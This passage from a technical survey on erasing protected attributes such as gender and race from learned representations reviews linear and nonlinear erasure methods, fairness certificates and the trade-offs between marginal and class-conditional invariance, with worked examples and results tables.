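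Confidence intervals have to account for the similarity between records from the same person. For 10,000 independent tweets, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% interval of about one point either way. If the tweets instead come from 20 authors with 500 each, and the attacker's successes on two tweets by the same author have a correlation of just 0.02, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + 499 × 0.02, or about 11. The interval then widens to more than three points either way, so a score of 53.5% would be barely distinguishable from chance. Liu and colleagues handle this by resampling whole patients instead of single records.

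An interval that includes chance still doesn't prove that A is gone, because a small enough test would always produce one. A better check is to set a tolerable level of leakage beforehand and see whether the upper end of the interval is below it. Even a balanced accuracy of 53% allows a demographic parity gap of 0.06, by the bound from Madras and colleagues. In the hospital study, the limit for choosing a model was 2.5 points above chance on the validation data. On the test data, the chosen model's intervals reached 1.9 points above chance for the linear attacker and 2.2 for the nonlinear one, so it would have met the same limit against those two attackers on that vector.

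## Erasing the attribute from a finished representation

An organisation that wants to remove A cannot always retrain its encoder. If a face recognition company retrained its encoder, every vector it stores would change and it would have to enrol all its users again. A post-hoc eraser leaves the encoder unchanged. It learns a map from Z to a new vector Z′ using records for which A is known, then applies it to all records. Most erasers need A only while they learn the map. Linear erasers offer an exact guarantee, which adversarial training lacks in practice, but only against linear attackers.

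### Linear guardedness

Z is linearly guarded if no linear classifier predicts A from Z better than a constant guess. A linear classifier computes a score w · Z + b, where w holds one weight for each coordinate of Z, and turns the score into a probability. If A is binary and predictions are evaluated by log loss, Z is linearly guarded exactly when it has the same mean in both groups. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved a more general version of this result in *LEACE* (2023).

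Suppose first that both groups have the mean m. Then the average score in each group is w · m + b, whatever the weights. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so a group's average loss is never lower than the loss at its average score. The classifier would therefore do at least as well if it gave everyone the same score, w · m + b.

Now suppose that the means differ by δ = E[Z | A = 1] − E[Z | A = 0], and let p be the share of people with A = 1. At the best constant guess, where all the weights are zero, the gradient of the log loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)δ. A small step in the direction of δ therefore gives a classifier with a lower loss than the constant guess.

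Groups with equal means can still differ in other ways. Suppose Z is a single number that is normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but with variance 1 in the first group and 4 in the second. An attacker can guess "second group" whenever the absolute value of Z exceeds 1.36, and "first group" otherwise. These guesses are right for 83% of the first group and 50% of the second, or about 66% on average.

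Even a linear rule can predict the group more accurately than chance here. Guessing "second group" whenever Z itself exceeds 1.36 is right for 91% of the first group and 25% of the second, an average of 58%. A lender that approved everyone above that threshold would approve 9% of the first group and 25% of the second. Linear guardedness equalises the groups' average scores but does not guarantee demographic parity, even for a linear classifier's decisions.

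*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) instead defines linear guardedness by accuracy. An attribute is guarded if no linear classifier predicts it more accurately than always guessing the larger group. By that definition, the Z in this example is not guarded. This definition has the opposite weakness when one group is small, because always guessing the larger group may then be the most accurate linear rule even though the means differ.

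### Removing directions one at a time

The first linear erasers removed hand-chosen directions from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors and place words with similar uses close together. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) found a gender direction from differences such as "he" minus "she", and removed it from words that ought to be neutral, such as the names of professions. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that such methods hide the bias without removing it. Words that used to lean male still lie close to one another after the procedure, as do words that used to lean female, and a new classifier can learn to tell the two sets apart. For example, "chemist" may no longer be closer to "he" than to "she", but its neighbours are still other scientific words that leaned male.

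Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, is the method that Ravfogel and colleagues propose in *Null It Out*. It learns the directions from data. The first round trains a linear classifier with weights w₁ to predict A from Z, and then multiplies every vector by

P₁ = I − w₁w₁ᵀ / |w₁|²,

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of each vector that lies along w₁ and leaves the rest unchanged, so the first classifier now gives everyone the same score. A new classifier may still find another direction that predicts A. The second round trains one on the projected vectors and removes its direction too, and the process continues until no linear classifier beats the majority guess. For a binary A, each round costs one dimension.

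Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on the 7,500 most male-leaning and 7,500 most female-leaning of the 150,000 most common words, along with 7,500 neutral ones. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy in telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Learning which directions to remove worked better than choosing them by hand. Ten rounds of INLP lowered the accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, from pairs such as "mother" and "father", lowered it only to 80.7%.

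But a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds. Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour test measures how strongly a profession's original gender lean correlates with the share of its 100 nearest neighbours that originally leaned the same way. That correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

Another test involved predicting people's professions from short online biographies, using representations from the language model BERT and about 393,000 biographies covering 28 professions. INLP with 300 classifiers lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2% and roughly halved the typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates, from 0.184 to 0.095. Each round used people from only one profession, to remove gender within the outcome classes. Accuracy fell more when A and Y were strongly correlated. In a sentiment task where 80% of the positive tweets but only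 20% of the negative ones were in African American English, INLP reduced the gap from 0.45 to 0.15 and accuracy from 84% to 67%. With balanced data, accuracy fell by one point, but the gap fell only from 0.19 to 0.16.

### The smallest change that equalises the means

INLP chooses each direction because it helps the current classifier, without considering how well the next classifier will do. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, combine the two steps in one game:

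max over P, min over w: L_A(w, PZ).

Here P is an orthogonal projection that removes a fixed number of dimensions, and L_A is the loss of a linear classifier with weights w that predicts A from PZ. The projection has to make even the best linear classifier predict A poorly. The search is difficult because the set of projection matrices is not convex, so RLACE searches a larger convex set and then rounds the answer to a true projection. RLACE is a form of adversarial training, but with a linear adversary and a fixed Z.

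LEACE does not need any training. Because equal means are enough, Belrose and colleagues could ask which map equalises them while moving the vectors as little as possible, in mean squared distance. Let μ be the overall mean of Z and Σ its covariance matrix. For a binary A, the answer is

Z′ = Z − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Z − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ].

The fraction is a single number for each person. Its average is exactly 1 higher in the group with A = 1 than in the other group, so subtracting δ times this number cancels the difference in means. For any number of groups, the formula is

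Z′ = Z − W⁺ P W (Z − μ).

W rescales Z so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, P projects onto the rescaled directions that covary with A, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

In two dimensions, the calculation is short. Take two equally large groups with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so that δ = (2, 0) and μ = (0, 0). Within each group, the first coordinate z₁ has variance 1, the second coordinate z₂ has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The difference between the groups adds 1 to the overall variance of z₁, so both coordinates have variance 2 overall and their covariance is still 1. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

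(z₁, z₂) → (z₂/2, z₂).

LEACE moves a person's vector from (3, 2) to (1, 2). It replaces z₁, where the means differ, with the best linear estimate of z₁ from z₂, where the means are equal. Setting z₁ to zero would also equalise the means, but it would change the vectors by 2 in mean squared distance, compared with 1.5 for LEACE.

INLP does much worse on this example. If the first classifier is a least-squares fit, its weights are proportional to (2, −1), because z₂ helps cancel some of the noise in z₁. Removing that direction leaves the group means 0.89 apart. If the groups are normally distributed, the best linear attacker's accuracy falls from 92% to 61%, still above the 50% expected by chance. A second round would remove the only remaining dimension and give everyone the same vector, whereas LEACE needs to remove only one dimension.

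LEACE does not take the task into account. Suppose z₁ and z₂ each have a covariance of 0.3 with Y. LEACE reduces the first coordinate's covariance with Y to 0.15 and leaves the second's at 0.3. SPLINCE, from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025), adds the condition that every covariance with Y must stay the same, and finds the smallest change that meets both conditions. Here it maps (z₁, z₂) to (z₂, z₂), which keeps both covariances at 0.3 but moves the vectors further than LEACE does, by 2 in mean squared distance. No change can meet both conditions if the covariances with Y are proportional to δ.

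SPLINCE and LEACE keep the same information in this example, since both outputs depend only on z₂. More generally, if two linear erasers remove only the direction δ, the output of each can be computed from the output of the other. A linear classifier retrained without restrictions therefore makes the same predictions from either. The choice between them matters when the classifier is already fixed and needs inputs like the original vectors, or when its training penalises large weights.

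### Linear erasure on faces

How well linear erasure hides A in practice depends on how the encoder represents A. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested linear erasure on vectors of 512 numbers from a face recognition network. They trained the erasers and the attackers on one collection of photographs and tested them on another collection of different people. The table gives the attackers' balanced accuracy in predicting gender.

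| | Linear attacker | Neural attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 65.1% | 95.8% |
| After LEACE | 48.0% | 96.0% |

LEACE removed the gender information that a linear attacker could use, but a neural attacker could still predict gender as accurately as before. Even before erasure, testing with only a linear attacker would have understated the leakage, because it found so little of the gender information available to the neural attacker.

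Because gender is a fixed property of a person, a vector that identifies someone perfectly also determines their gender. Removing gender completely therefore makes face recognition less accurate. Öztürk and colleagues measure leakage as the balanced accuracy of the strongest of four kinds of attacker, and usefulness as the true match rate, the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts. They set the threshold so that one in 1,000 pairs of different people match by mistake.

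An eraser that removes dimensions could reduce leakage by discarding information of every kind. To check for this, Öztürk and colleagues added two controls that never use gender labels. One keeps randomly chosen coordinates, and the other uses principal component analysis (PCA) to keep the directions in which the vectors vary most. Their own method, TEMPER, starts from the PCA solution and trains the linear map to make a neural classifier's gender predictions as uncertain as possible, with a penalty for changing the similarity between vectors of the same person. Multi-IVE, an older method, uses gender labels to choose which principal components to remove.

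| Method | Dimensions kept | Gender leakage | True match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 512 | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| PCA | 128 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| PCA | 42 | 70.7% | 92.0% |
| PCA | 22 | 58.4% | 82.3% |
| Multi-IVE | 128 | 75.2% | 90.2% |
| TEMPER, weak privacy term | 42 | 54.5% | 92.1% |
| TEMPER, strong privacy term | 42 | 51.7% | 81.0% |

PCA with 42 dimensions beats Multi-IVE on both measures, even though PCA does not use the protected attribute. Without this control, Multi-IVE would seem fairly successful at erasing the attribute. Adding LEACE to PCA changed the neural attacker's accuracy by less than one point. TEMPER does better than the control, with far lower leakage than PCA at the same true match rate. But at 22 dimensions, PCA alone accounts for more than 80% of TEMPER's reduction in leakage.

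TEMPER's results for ethnicity are weaker than they first appear. With attackers trained on the original collection, leakage fell to within 2.5 points of chance, which is 25% for four groups, and the true match rate was 79.6%. Öztürk and colleagues then trained attackers on half the people in each test collection and attacked the other half. Every version of TEMPER they tested this way leaked more than 2.5 points above chance, and leakage for one version rose from 36.2% to 53.4%.

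They also tested whether removing gender made face recognition fairer. With one threshold for everyone, the original system's false match rate was 1.35 times the average for women and 0.74 times for men. For a version of TEMPER with 57% leakage, the figures were 1.04 and 0.96. LEACE left the inequality as it was. TEMPER nearly equalised false matches, but it made the system reject more genuine matches in both groups, and still more for women (7.8%) than for men (4.5%). If the groups' false match rates count only pairs of the same gender, as is usual, mistaken matches between men and women must also have increased, because TEMPER lowered both groups' rates while the overall rate stayed at one in 1,000.

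### Nonlinear erasers

INLP has a direct nonlinear extension. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, replace the linear classifier with a small neural network whose output f(Z) is positive for one group and negative for the other. Their method, iterative gradient-based projection, moves each vector towards the boundary where f is zero:

Z′ = Z − f(Z) ∇f(Z) / |∇f(Z)|².

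If f were linear, this step would move each vector exactly onto the boundary and would be the same as a round of INLP. With a neural network, the step reaches the boundary only approximately. The method then trains a new network on the moved vectors and repeats the step. The ordinary log-loss gradient would barely move the vectors that reveal most about A because, as in adversarial training, it is tiny when the classifier is confident.

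On the gendered word vectors from the INLP experiments, Iskander and colleagues measured leakage with a linear attacker and a nonlinear one.

| Method | Linear attacker | Nonlinear attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| RLACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| Kernel version of RLACE | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| Gradient-based projection | 56.6% | 69.9% |

Gradient-based projection removed much more than the others, but 69.9% is still well above chance. The kernel version of RLACE performs linear erasure after a fixed nonlinear transformation of Z, and an attacker that uses a different transformation can still recover the attribute.

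The nonlinear attacker here was a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. Ravfogel and colleagues had tried the same type of attacker after INLP and reported only chance accuracy. The number of INLP rounds or the kernel's settings may explain the difference. They also tried a neural network, which reached 85.0% accuracy. Without that result, their nonlinear test would have suggested that INLP removes all information about the attribute.

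FaRM, by Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), tries to make the members of each group less alike. It uses the rate-distortion function, which approximates how many bits it takes to describe a set of vectors to a given precision. For n vectors with d coordinates, stacked as the columns of a matrix M, this is

R(M) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) M Mᵀ),

where ε is the allowed error. R is large when the vectors spread out in many directions. FaRM trains a neural network to increase R within each group, which breaks up the common features that a classifier could use to recognise the group. But R depends only on averages of products of coordinates. It can't distinguish two groups that have the same averages but differently shaped distributions, so a large R does not prove that A is gone.

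Three newer methods compare the groups' whole distributions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) learns an orthogonal projection onto r dimensions that minimises the MMD between the groups, the same measure of distributional difference that the Variational Fair Autoencoder uses. The user chooses r, and a smaller r removes more of A but also more of the other information. The method works better if LEACE first equalises the groups' means, because the MMD penalty alone can leave a strong linear signal.

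Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, and Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. For n people it is

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(K H L H),

where K holds the similarity of every pair of vectors, L holds the similarity of every pair of attribute labels, and H subtracts averages. With enough data and a suitable similarity function, it is zero only if the vectors and A are independent. For a binary A, it is essentially the MMD in another form. If L is 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise, HSIC equals 2p²(1 − p)² times the MMD. These three methods therefore penalise almost the same thing, and the main differences are in the maps they learn and in how they keep useful information.

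Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, changes the representation gradually. In each round, it first trains an encoder to lower the HSIC with A while keeping a high HSIC with the original vector, the previous round's vector and, if available, Y. It then solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of the new vector that covary strongly with the information to be kept and not at all with A. It uses the outputs of these functions as the input to the next round. This second step makes the useful information easier for the next encoder to preserve.

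Simai and colleagues train an encoder that turns Z into a code Z′ and a decoder that reconstructs Z from Z′ and A. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between Z′ and A. The Variational Fair Autoencoder also gives A to its decoder. Simai and colleagues add an analysis of when the approach works and tests on the representations of language models, but they do not claim a new way of enforcing independence.

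### How well the nonlinear erasers did

All these groups tested their methods on the biographies, with gender as A and profession as Y. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared their density matching with FaRM and KRaM, a kernel version of FaRM. Always guessing the more common gender would be correct 53.5% of the time.

| Method | Gender, nonlinear attacker | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.4% | 80.0% |
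| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEACE, then density matching, r = 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then density matching, r = 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Density matching has the better trade-off here, but FaRM did better on tweets, where A was race, inferred from dialect, and the labels were balanced. FaRM left 53.7% leakage and predicted sentiment with 73.9% accuracy. The best figures for density matching at r = 15 were 56.8% leakage in one version and 70.2% accuracy in another. Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest that their projection, being linear, has to remove too many dimensions when the representation encodes A in a nonlinear way. Their main comparisons also lack a control like the one in the face study, even though going from 768 dimensions to 150 would hide some gender information whichever dimensions they kept.

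Akbari and colleagues got worse results for the older methods. On the biographies and two tweet tasks, the best of them left leakage 8 to 12 points above chance, or 12 to 14 points when BERT had been fine-tuned for the task. Obliviator brought the strongest attacker close to chance on all three. The difference in attackers probably explains part of the disagreement over FaRM and KRaM. Saillenfest and Lemberger used a standard network from a popular software library, while Akbari and colleagues tried several nonlinear attackers and reported the most successful.

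Removing this much can substantially lower accuracy on the main task. Simai and colleagues report that when Obliviator had reduced gender accuracy on the biographies to about 56%, profession accuracy was also about 56%, or 61% if Obliviator had used the profession labels. Their own method kept profession accuracy at about 74% for the same gender accuracy, without using those labels. For every method, they reported the run with the best trade-off out of five random starts, so a typical run of any of them would probably do somewhat worse.

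The loss of accuracy also depends on the encoder. When Akbari and colleagues used a larger language model, DeepSeek, and gave Obliviator the profession labels, Obliviator could remove gender with only a mild loss. They conclude that the trade-off on smaller models reflects how those models mix information about profession and gender, and not necessarily an inherent link between the two.

Simai and colleagues also attacked their codes with other types of classifier. On the biographies, these recovered gender with 54% to 57% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the larger group. The results varied more when the task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. A neural network recovered race with 52.9% accuracy, but a simple classifier that looks up the most similar vectors reached 57.3%, where chance was 50.1%.

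A more sensitive check tests for dependence without using a classifier. Simai and colleagues computed the HSIC between the code and A on held-out tweets, then recomputed it after each of 500 shuffles of the labels for A. The test rejects independence if the original value is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones. They ran the test on 20 separate samples of each size. If the codes are independent of A, the test should still reject independence for about one sample in 20.

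| Representation and task | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT vectors, either task | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Erased codes, mention task | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Erased codes, sentiment task | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

After erasure, the test rejects independence in at least half of the samples of 5,000 tweets, so the codes still depend on race. This dependence does not show up in samples of 1,000 tweets. It is much weaker than before erasure, since the HSIC fell by a factor of at least 67 on the sentiment task and 84 on the mention task.

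### Guarantees against every attacker

Simai and colleagues do prove a theorem that covers nonlinear attackers. If the decoder reconstructs Z perfectly and the code is independent of A, then no other function of Z that is independent of A keeps more information about Z. The proof assumes that Z is determined by A and a second variable U, that both can be recovered from Z, and that U is independent of A. This last assumption fails if, for example, women are more common in some professions and the profession is part of U. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the code is independent of A. It gives a reason to use reconstruction to preserve information, but it doesn't show that a trained encoder has removed A, and the permutation test shows that theirs had not.

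A certificate has to bound what any classifier could do with the representation that training produced. Under the bound from Madras and colleagues, knowing the balanced accuracy of the best possible adversary is enough, but it normally can't be calculated. Two methods make this calculation possible by restricting the encoder.

*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) uses invertible neural networks, one for each group, whose effect on a probability density is easy to compute. Let p_a be the density of the inputs in group a, and let f_a be that group's network. The density of Z in the group is then

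q_a(z) = p_a(f_a⁻¹(z)) · |det J_a(z)|,

where J_a is the matrix of derivatives of f_a⁻¹. Training brings q₀ and q₁ close together. The best adversary simply guesses whichever group has the higher density at z, so there is no need to train one, and sampling gives an estimate of its balanced accuracy. The input can be a row of data or a vector from an existing encoder.

The certificate assumes that p₀ and p₁ are known, but in practice another model has to estimate them. Suppose the estimated probability of any event is wrong by at most ε₀ for p₀ and ε₁ for p₁. An invertible map preserves these bounds, so the true gap can exceed the calculated limit by up to ε₀ + ε₁. If the calculated limit is 0.05 and each estimate can be off by 0.1, the guaranteed limit is only 0.25. For images or text, even this accuracy is very hard to establish. The method also needs A for each new person to choose the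 right network.

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) avoids estimating densities by allowing Z to take only a few values. Its encoder is a decision tree, trained so that each leaf is informative about Y but contains a similar share of each group. Everyone in the same leaf gets the same Z. The best adversary then depends only on what fraction of each group falls into each leaf, which can be estimated from a held-out sample.

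Suppose a tree has four leaves and the auditor has 5,000 held-out people from each group. The first group is divided among the leaves in the proportions 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, and the second in the proportions 25%, 30%, 20% and 25%. A classifier that reads only the leaf can only choose which leaves get a positive decision. Choosing the first leaf alone produces the largest gap in the sample, 0.05, because it gives positive decisions to 30% of one group and 25% of the other. Only 14 choices don't treat everyone the same, so Hoeffding's inequality can bound the sampling error for all of them at once. With 95% confidence, no classifier on these leaves has a gap above 0.084 in the population. FARE's calculation differs in the details but follows the same reasoning.

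This certificate doesn't require the right density model or the strongest attacker, but it does assume that the held-out people are a random sample of the population where the classifier will operate, and that later users see only the leaf and none of the original features. Restricting the encoder to a few leaves loses information, because it discards every difference between people in the same leaf. Adding leaves keeps more information but weakens the certificate. With 100 leaves and the same 10,000 people, the allowance for sampling error in this simple calculation rises from 0.034 to 0.12.

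## Removing the attribute overall or within each outcome class

Most of the erasers and certificates described so far are designed to give Z the same distribution in every group. When base rates differ, this goal conflicts with accurate prediction, because anything that reveals Y also reveals something about A. An alternative is to remove only the information about A that remains among people with the same Y.

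### Two kinds of invariance

A representation has marginal invariance if

P(Z | A = 0) = P(Z | A = 1),

and class-conditional invariance if

P(Z | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Z | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Parikh and colleagues match each kind of invariance to a fairness definition. A classifier that uses only Z gives a positive decision whenever Z falls in some set S. Under marginal invariance, P(Z ∈ S | A = a) is the same in both groups, so the groups get positive decisions at the same rate, which is demographic parity. Under class-conditional invariance, P(Z ∈ S | A = a, Y = y) is the same in both groups for each y, so the true and false positive rates match, which is equalized odds. Both results hold for every such classifier and every threshold, as long as neither uses A.

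A useful representation cannot have both properties when base rates differ. Let π_a be the base rate of group a. If Z has class-conditional invariance, let s_y be the share of people with Y = y whose Z falls in S. Then

P(Z ∈ S | A = a) = π_a s₁ + (1 − π_a) s₀,

and the difference between the groups is (π₁ − π₀)(s₁ − s₀). For this to be zero whatever S is, either the base rates must be equal or Z must carry no information about Y.

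When base rates are equal, the two properties no longer conflict, but one still does not imply the other. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the example given earlier, where Y and A are independent coin flips and Z is 1 when they differ. Z is independent of A, yet anyone who knows Y can work out A from Z.

### The error that demographic parity requires

Demographic parity sets a lower limit on the number of errors. Let e_a be the error rate in group a and q_a the share of the group that gets a positive prediction. Each error moves the number of positive predictions away from the number of actual positives by one at most, so |q_a − π_a| is no larger than e_a. The difference in base rates therefore satisfies

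|π₀ − π₁| ≤ |π₀ − q₀| + |q₀ − q₁| + |q₁ − π₁| ≤ e₀ + |q₀ − q₁| + e₁.

The middle term is the demographic parity gap, so

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − |q₀ − q₁|.

If the gap is zero, the two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference in base rates, so at least one group's error rate is at least half that difference. Parikh and colleagues credit the bound to *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2019), among others. The proof here follows *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019).

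In the running example, the error rates must sum to at least 40%. Suppose a model has access to everyone's true label and selects 40% of each group as accurately as possible.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Actual positives | 600 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Selected | 400, all positive | 400, of whom 200 are positive |
| True positive rate | 67% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 25% |
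| Error rate | 20% | 20% |

The two groups' error rates sum to 40%, the lowest total possible for a model with demographic parity. But the model is far from satisfying equalized odds. It rejects a third of the qualified people in the first group and accepts a quarter of the unqualified people in the second.

In this example, both groups have the same error rate, a condition called accuracy parity. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) suggests accuracy parity as an alternative to demographic parity because it does not rule out a perfect predictor. Its weakness is that it does not distinguish between types of error. Here, all of one group's errors are wrongful rejections and all of the other's are wrongful acceptances.

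At any selection rate between 20% and 60%, the two groups' error rates add up to 40%, but the split between them changes. At 60%, the model makes no errors in the first group and misclassifies 40% of the second. If the second group made up only 5% of the population, the overall error rate would be 2%. Zhao and Gordon point out that overall accuracy can be high even when the error rate in a small group is large.

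They also extend the bound to representations that still leak some information about A. If the best adversary has a balanced accuracy of 56%, the bound from Madras and colleagues limits the parity gap to 0.12, so the error rates in the running example still sum to at least 28%. Zhao, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, prove a related bound that replaces the difference in base rates with a third of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' labels. That bound is much weaker in the running example. The minimum total error it gives is about 4% when nothing leaks and zero when the best adversary has a balanced accuracy of 56%.

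An ordinary model may already make more errors than the bound requires, so the bound cannot be used to predict how much accuracy an existing model will lose. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on the Adult data, where the base rates differ by 0.197. Without an adversary, the error rates of men and women summed to 0.275 and the parity gap was 0.189. An adversary with a weight of 5 cut the gap to 0.032 and raised the sum to 0.295. A weight of 50 cut the gap only slightly more, to 0.028, but raised the sum to 0.360.

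Zhao and Gordon also prove that matching representations across groups brings the groups' error rates closer together if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same in both groups. In their experiment, the difference in error rates hardly changed, from 0.115 without an adversary to between 0.106 and 0.116 with one.

### Calibration in each group

Class-conditional invariance allows perfect prediction, but it prevents an imperfect model's scores from being calibrated in both groups when base rates differ. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person with representation z is positive are

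[π_a / (1 − π_a)] × [p(z | Y = 1) / p(z | Y = 0)].

The second factor is the same in both groups. In the running example, the first factor is 1.5 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, so for the same z, the odds of being positive are six times as high in the first group. If some z is equally common among positives and negatives, 60% of the people with that z are positive in the first group and only 20% in the second. A score computed from Z is the same for everyone with that z, whichever group they are in.

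Marginal invariance is worse for calibration. Parikh and colleagues measure how far each group's average score falls short of its actual rate of positives, and call the difference between the groups the calibration bias. Under marginal invariance, the groups have the same average score, so this difference equals the full difference in base rates, or 0.4 in the running example. Under class-conditional invariance, it is

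|π₀ − π₁| × [1 − (r₁ − r₀)],

where r₁ and r₀ are the average scores of positives and negatives. If these are 0.7 and 0.2, the calibration bias is 0.2, and it shrinks further as the model separates the outcomes better.

### Seven prediction tasks

Parikh and colleagues compared the two kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The X-ray tasks were to detect oedema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), with sex as A. They enforced invariance with Fair Normalizing Flows, the invertible networks described earlier. The researchers also widened the gap in base rates between groups by discarding half the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate, in both the training and test data.

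Each cell below gives the results for ordinary training, marginal alignment and class-conditional alignment, in that order.

| Data | Task AUROC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89, 0.79, 0.86 | 0.40, 0.04, 0.17 | 0.28, 0.40, 0.08 | 0.02, 0.23, 0.15 |
| Dutch census | 0.90, 0.71, 0.89 | 0.30, 0.01, 0.27 | 0.05, 0.31, 0.03 | 0.22, 0.44, 0.23 |
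| Communities and Crime | 0.85, 0.67, 0.85 | 0.43, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.28, 0.28 | 0.23, 0.55, 0.29 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75, 0.68, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.08, 0.14, 0.01 | 0.08, 0.11, 0.09 |
| Compas | 0.71, 0.64, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.02, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.13, 0.24, 0.20 |
| Oedema | 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.15, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.10, 0.07 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.85, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.13, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.09, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.07, 0.05 |

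The Dutch census data show the conflict most clearly. The task is to predict who has a high-level occupation, and in the altered training data 62% of men and 20% of women have one. Marginal alignment almost closed the parity gap, but it raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the AUROC for predicting occupation from 0.90 to 0.71. It also did not make sex harder to recover among people with the same label, where attackers reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.77 after ordinary training. Class-conditional alignment lowered the attackers' AUROC to 0.56 and the equalized odds gap to 0.03, with almost no loss of AUROC for predicting occupation.

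Class-conditional alignment gave the smallest equalized odds gap on every dataset except Communities and Crime, where one group had fewer than 80 people in one outcome class. It worsened calibration on every dataset, most of all on Adult, where ordinary training had almost no calibration bias. On the Dutch data, the ordinarily trained model was already badly calibrated, perhaps because the features didn't separate the sexes well enough for the model to learn their different base rates.

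Marginal alignment sometimes improved equalized odds, narrowing the gap on Compas and on both X-ray tasks. The ordinary oedema model had a parity gap of 0.15 although the base rates in the test data differed by only 0.10, so it exaggerated the difference between men and women. Marginal alignment at about half strength cut the equalized odds gap from 0.10 to 0.02, but at nearly full strength the gap was 0.05. Moderate removal can therefore help when a model depends on A more than the base rates justify.

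The threshold also matters. For the table, Parikh and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the difference between the true and false positive rates on validation data. At the usual threshold of 0.5, marginal alignment on Adult has an equalized odds gap of 0.06, compared with 0.39 for ordinary training, because it gives hardly anyone a positive prediction. The Dutch result holds at both thresholds.

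The paper's averages for class-conditional alignment also don't match the results for individual training runs in an appendix. On Adult, the three runs have equalized odds gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48, but the main table gives an average of 0.08. Other appendix tables agree with the main one, so the list probably comes from runs with different settings. Still, the class-conditional results deserve some caution until someone resolves the discrepancy.

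Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer marginal invariance to class-conditional invariance. That seems right if Y accurately records the outcome that matters. If Y is biased, as arrest records can be, using class-conditional invariance means accepting the difference in base rates as genuine, so there is again a case for demographic parity. Marginal invariance may also be the right aim if the owner wants to prevent recipients of Z from learning A by any route, including through Y.

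### When base rates change

A change in base rates can break marginal invariance while leaving class-conditional invariance intact. Suppose the share of positives changes in one group, but the positives and negatives in each group look the same as before. A fixed encoder then produces the same distribution of Z as before for each combination of A and Y, so class-conditional invariance still holds. But each group's overall distribution of Z is a mixture of the distributions for its positives and negatives, and the proportions have changed in one group, so marginal invariance can fail. For example, if Z is the true label, both kinds of invariance hold when both groups have a base rate of 40%. With the running example's rates of 60% and 20%, only class-conditional invariance holds.

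Parikh and colleagues tested this by training on data with equal base rates and then widening the difference between the base rates in the test data. The parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19 with marginal alignment and from 0.01 to 0.32 with class-conditional alignment. The equalized odds gap with class-conditional alignment fell from 0.05 to 0.03.

They created these changes by discarding positive examples at random, which guarantees that the remaining positives look the same as before. Real changes may also alter what the positives look like. In one of their examples, a disease becomes more common in one group because doctors adopt diagnostic criteria that suit the group better. New criteria would probably also change which patients count as ill, for instance by adding milder cases, and then the proof would no longer apply.

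### Differences within an outcome class

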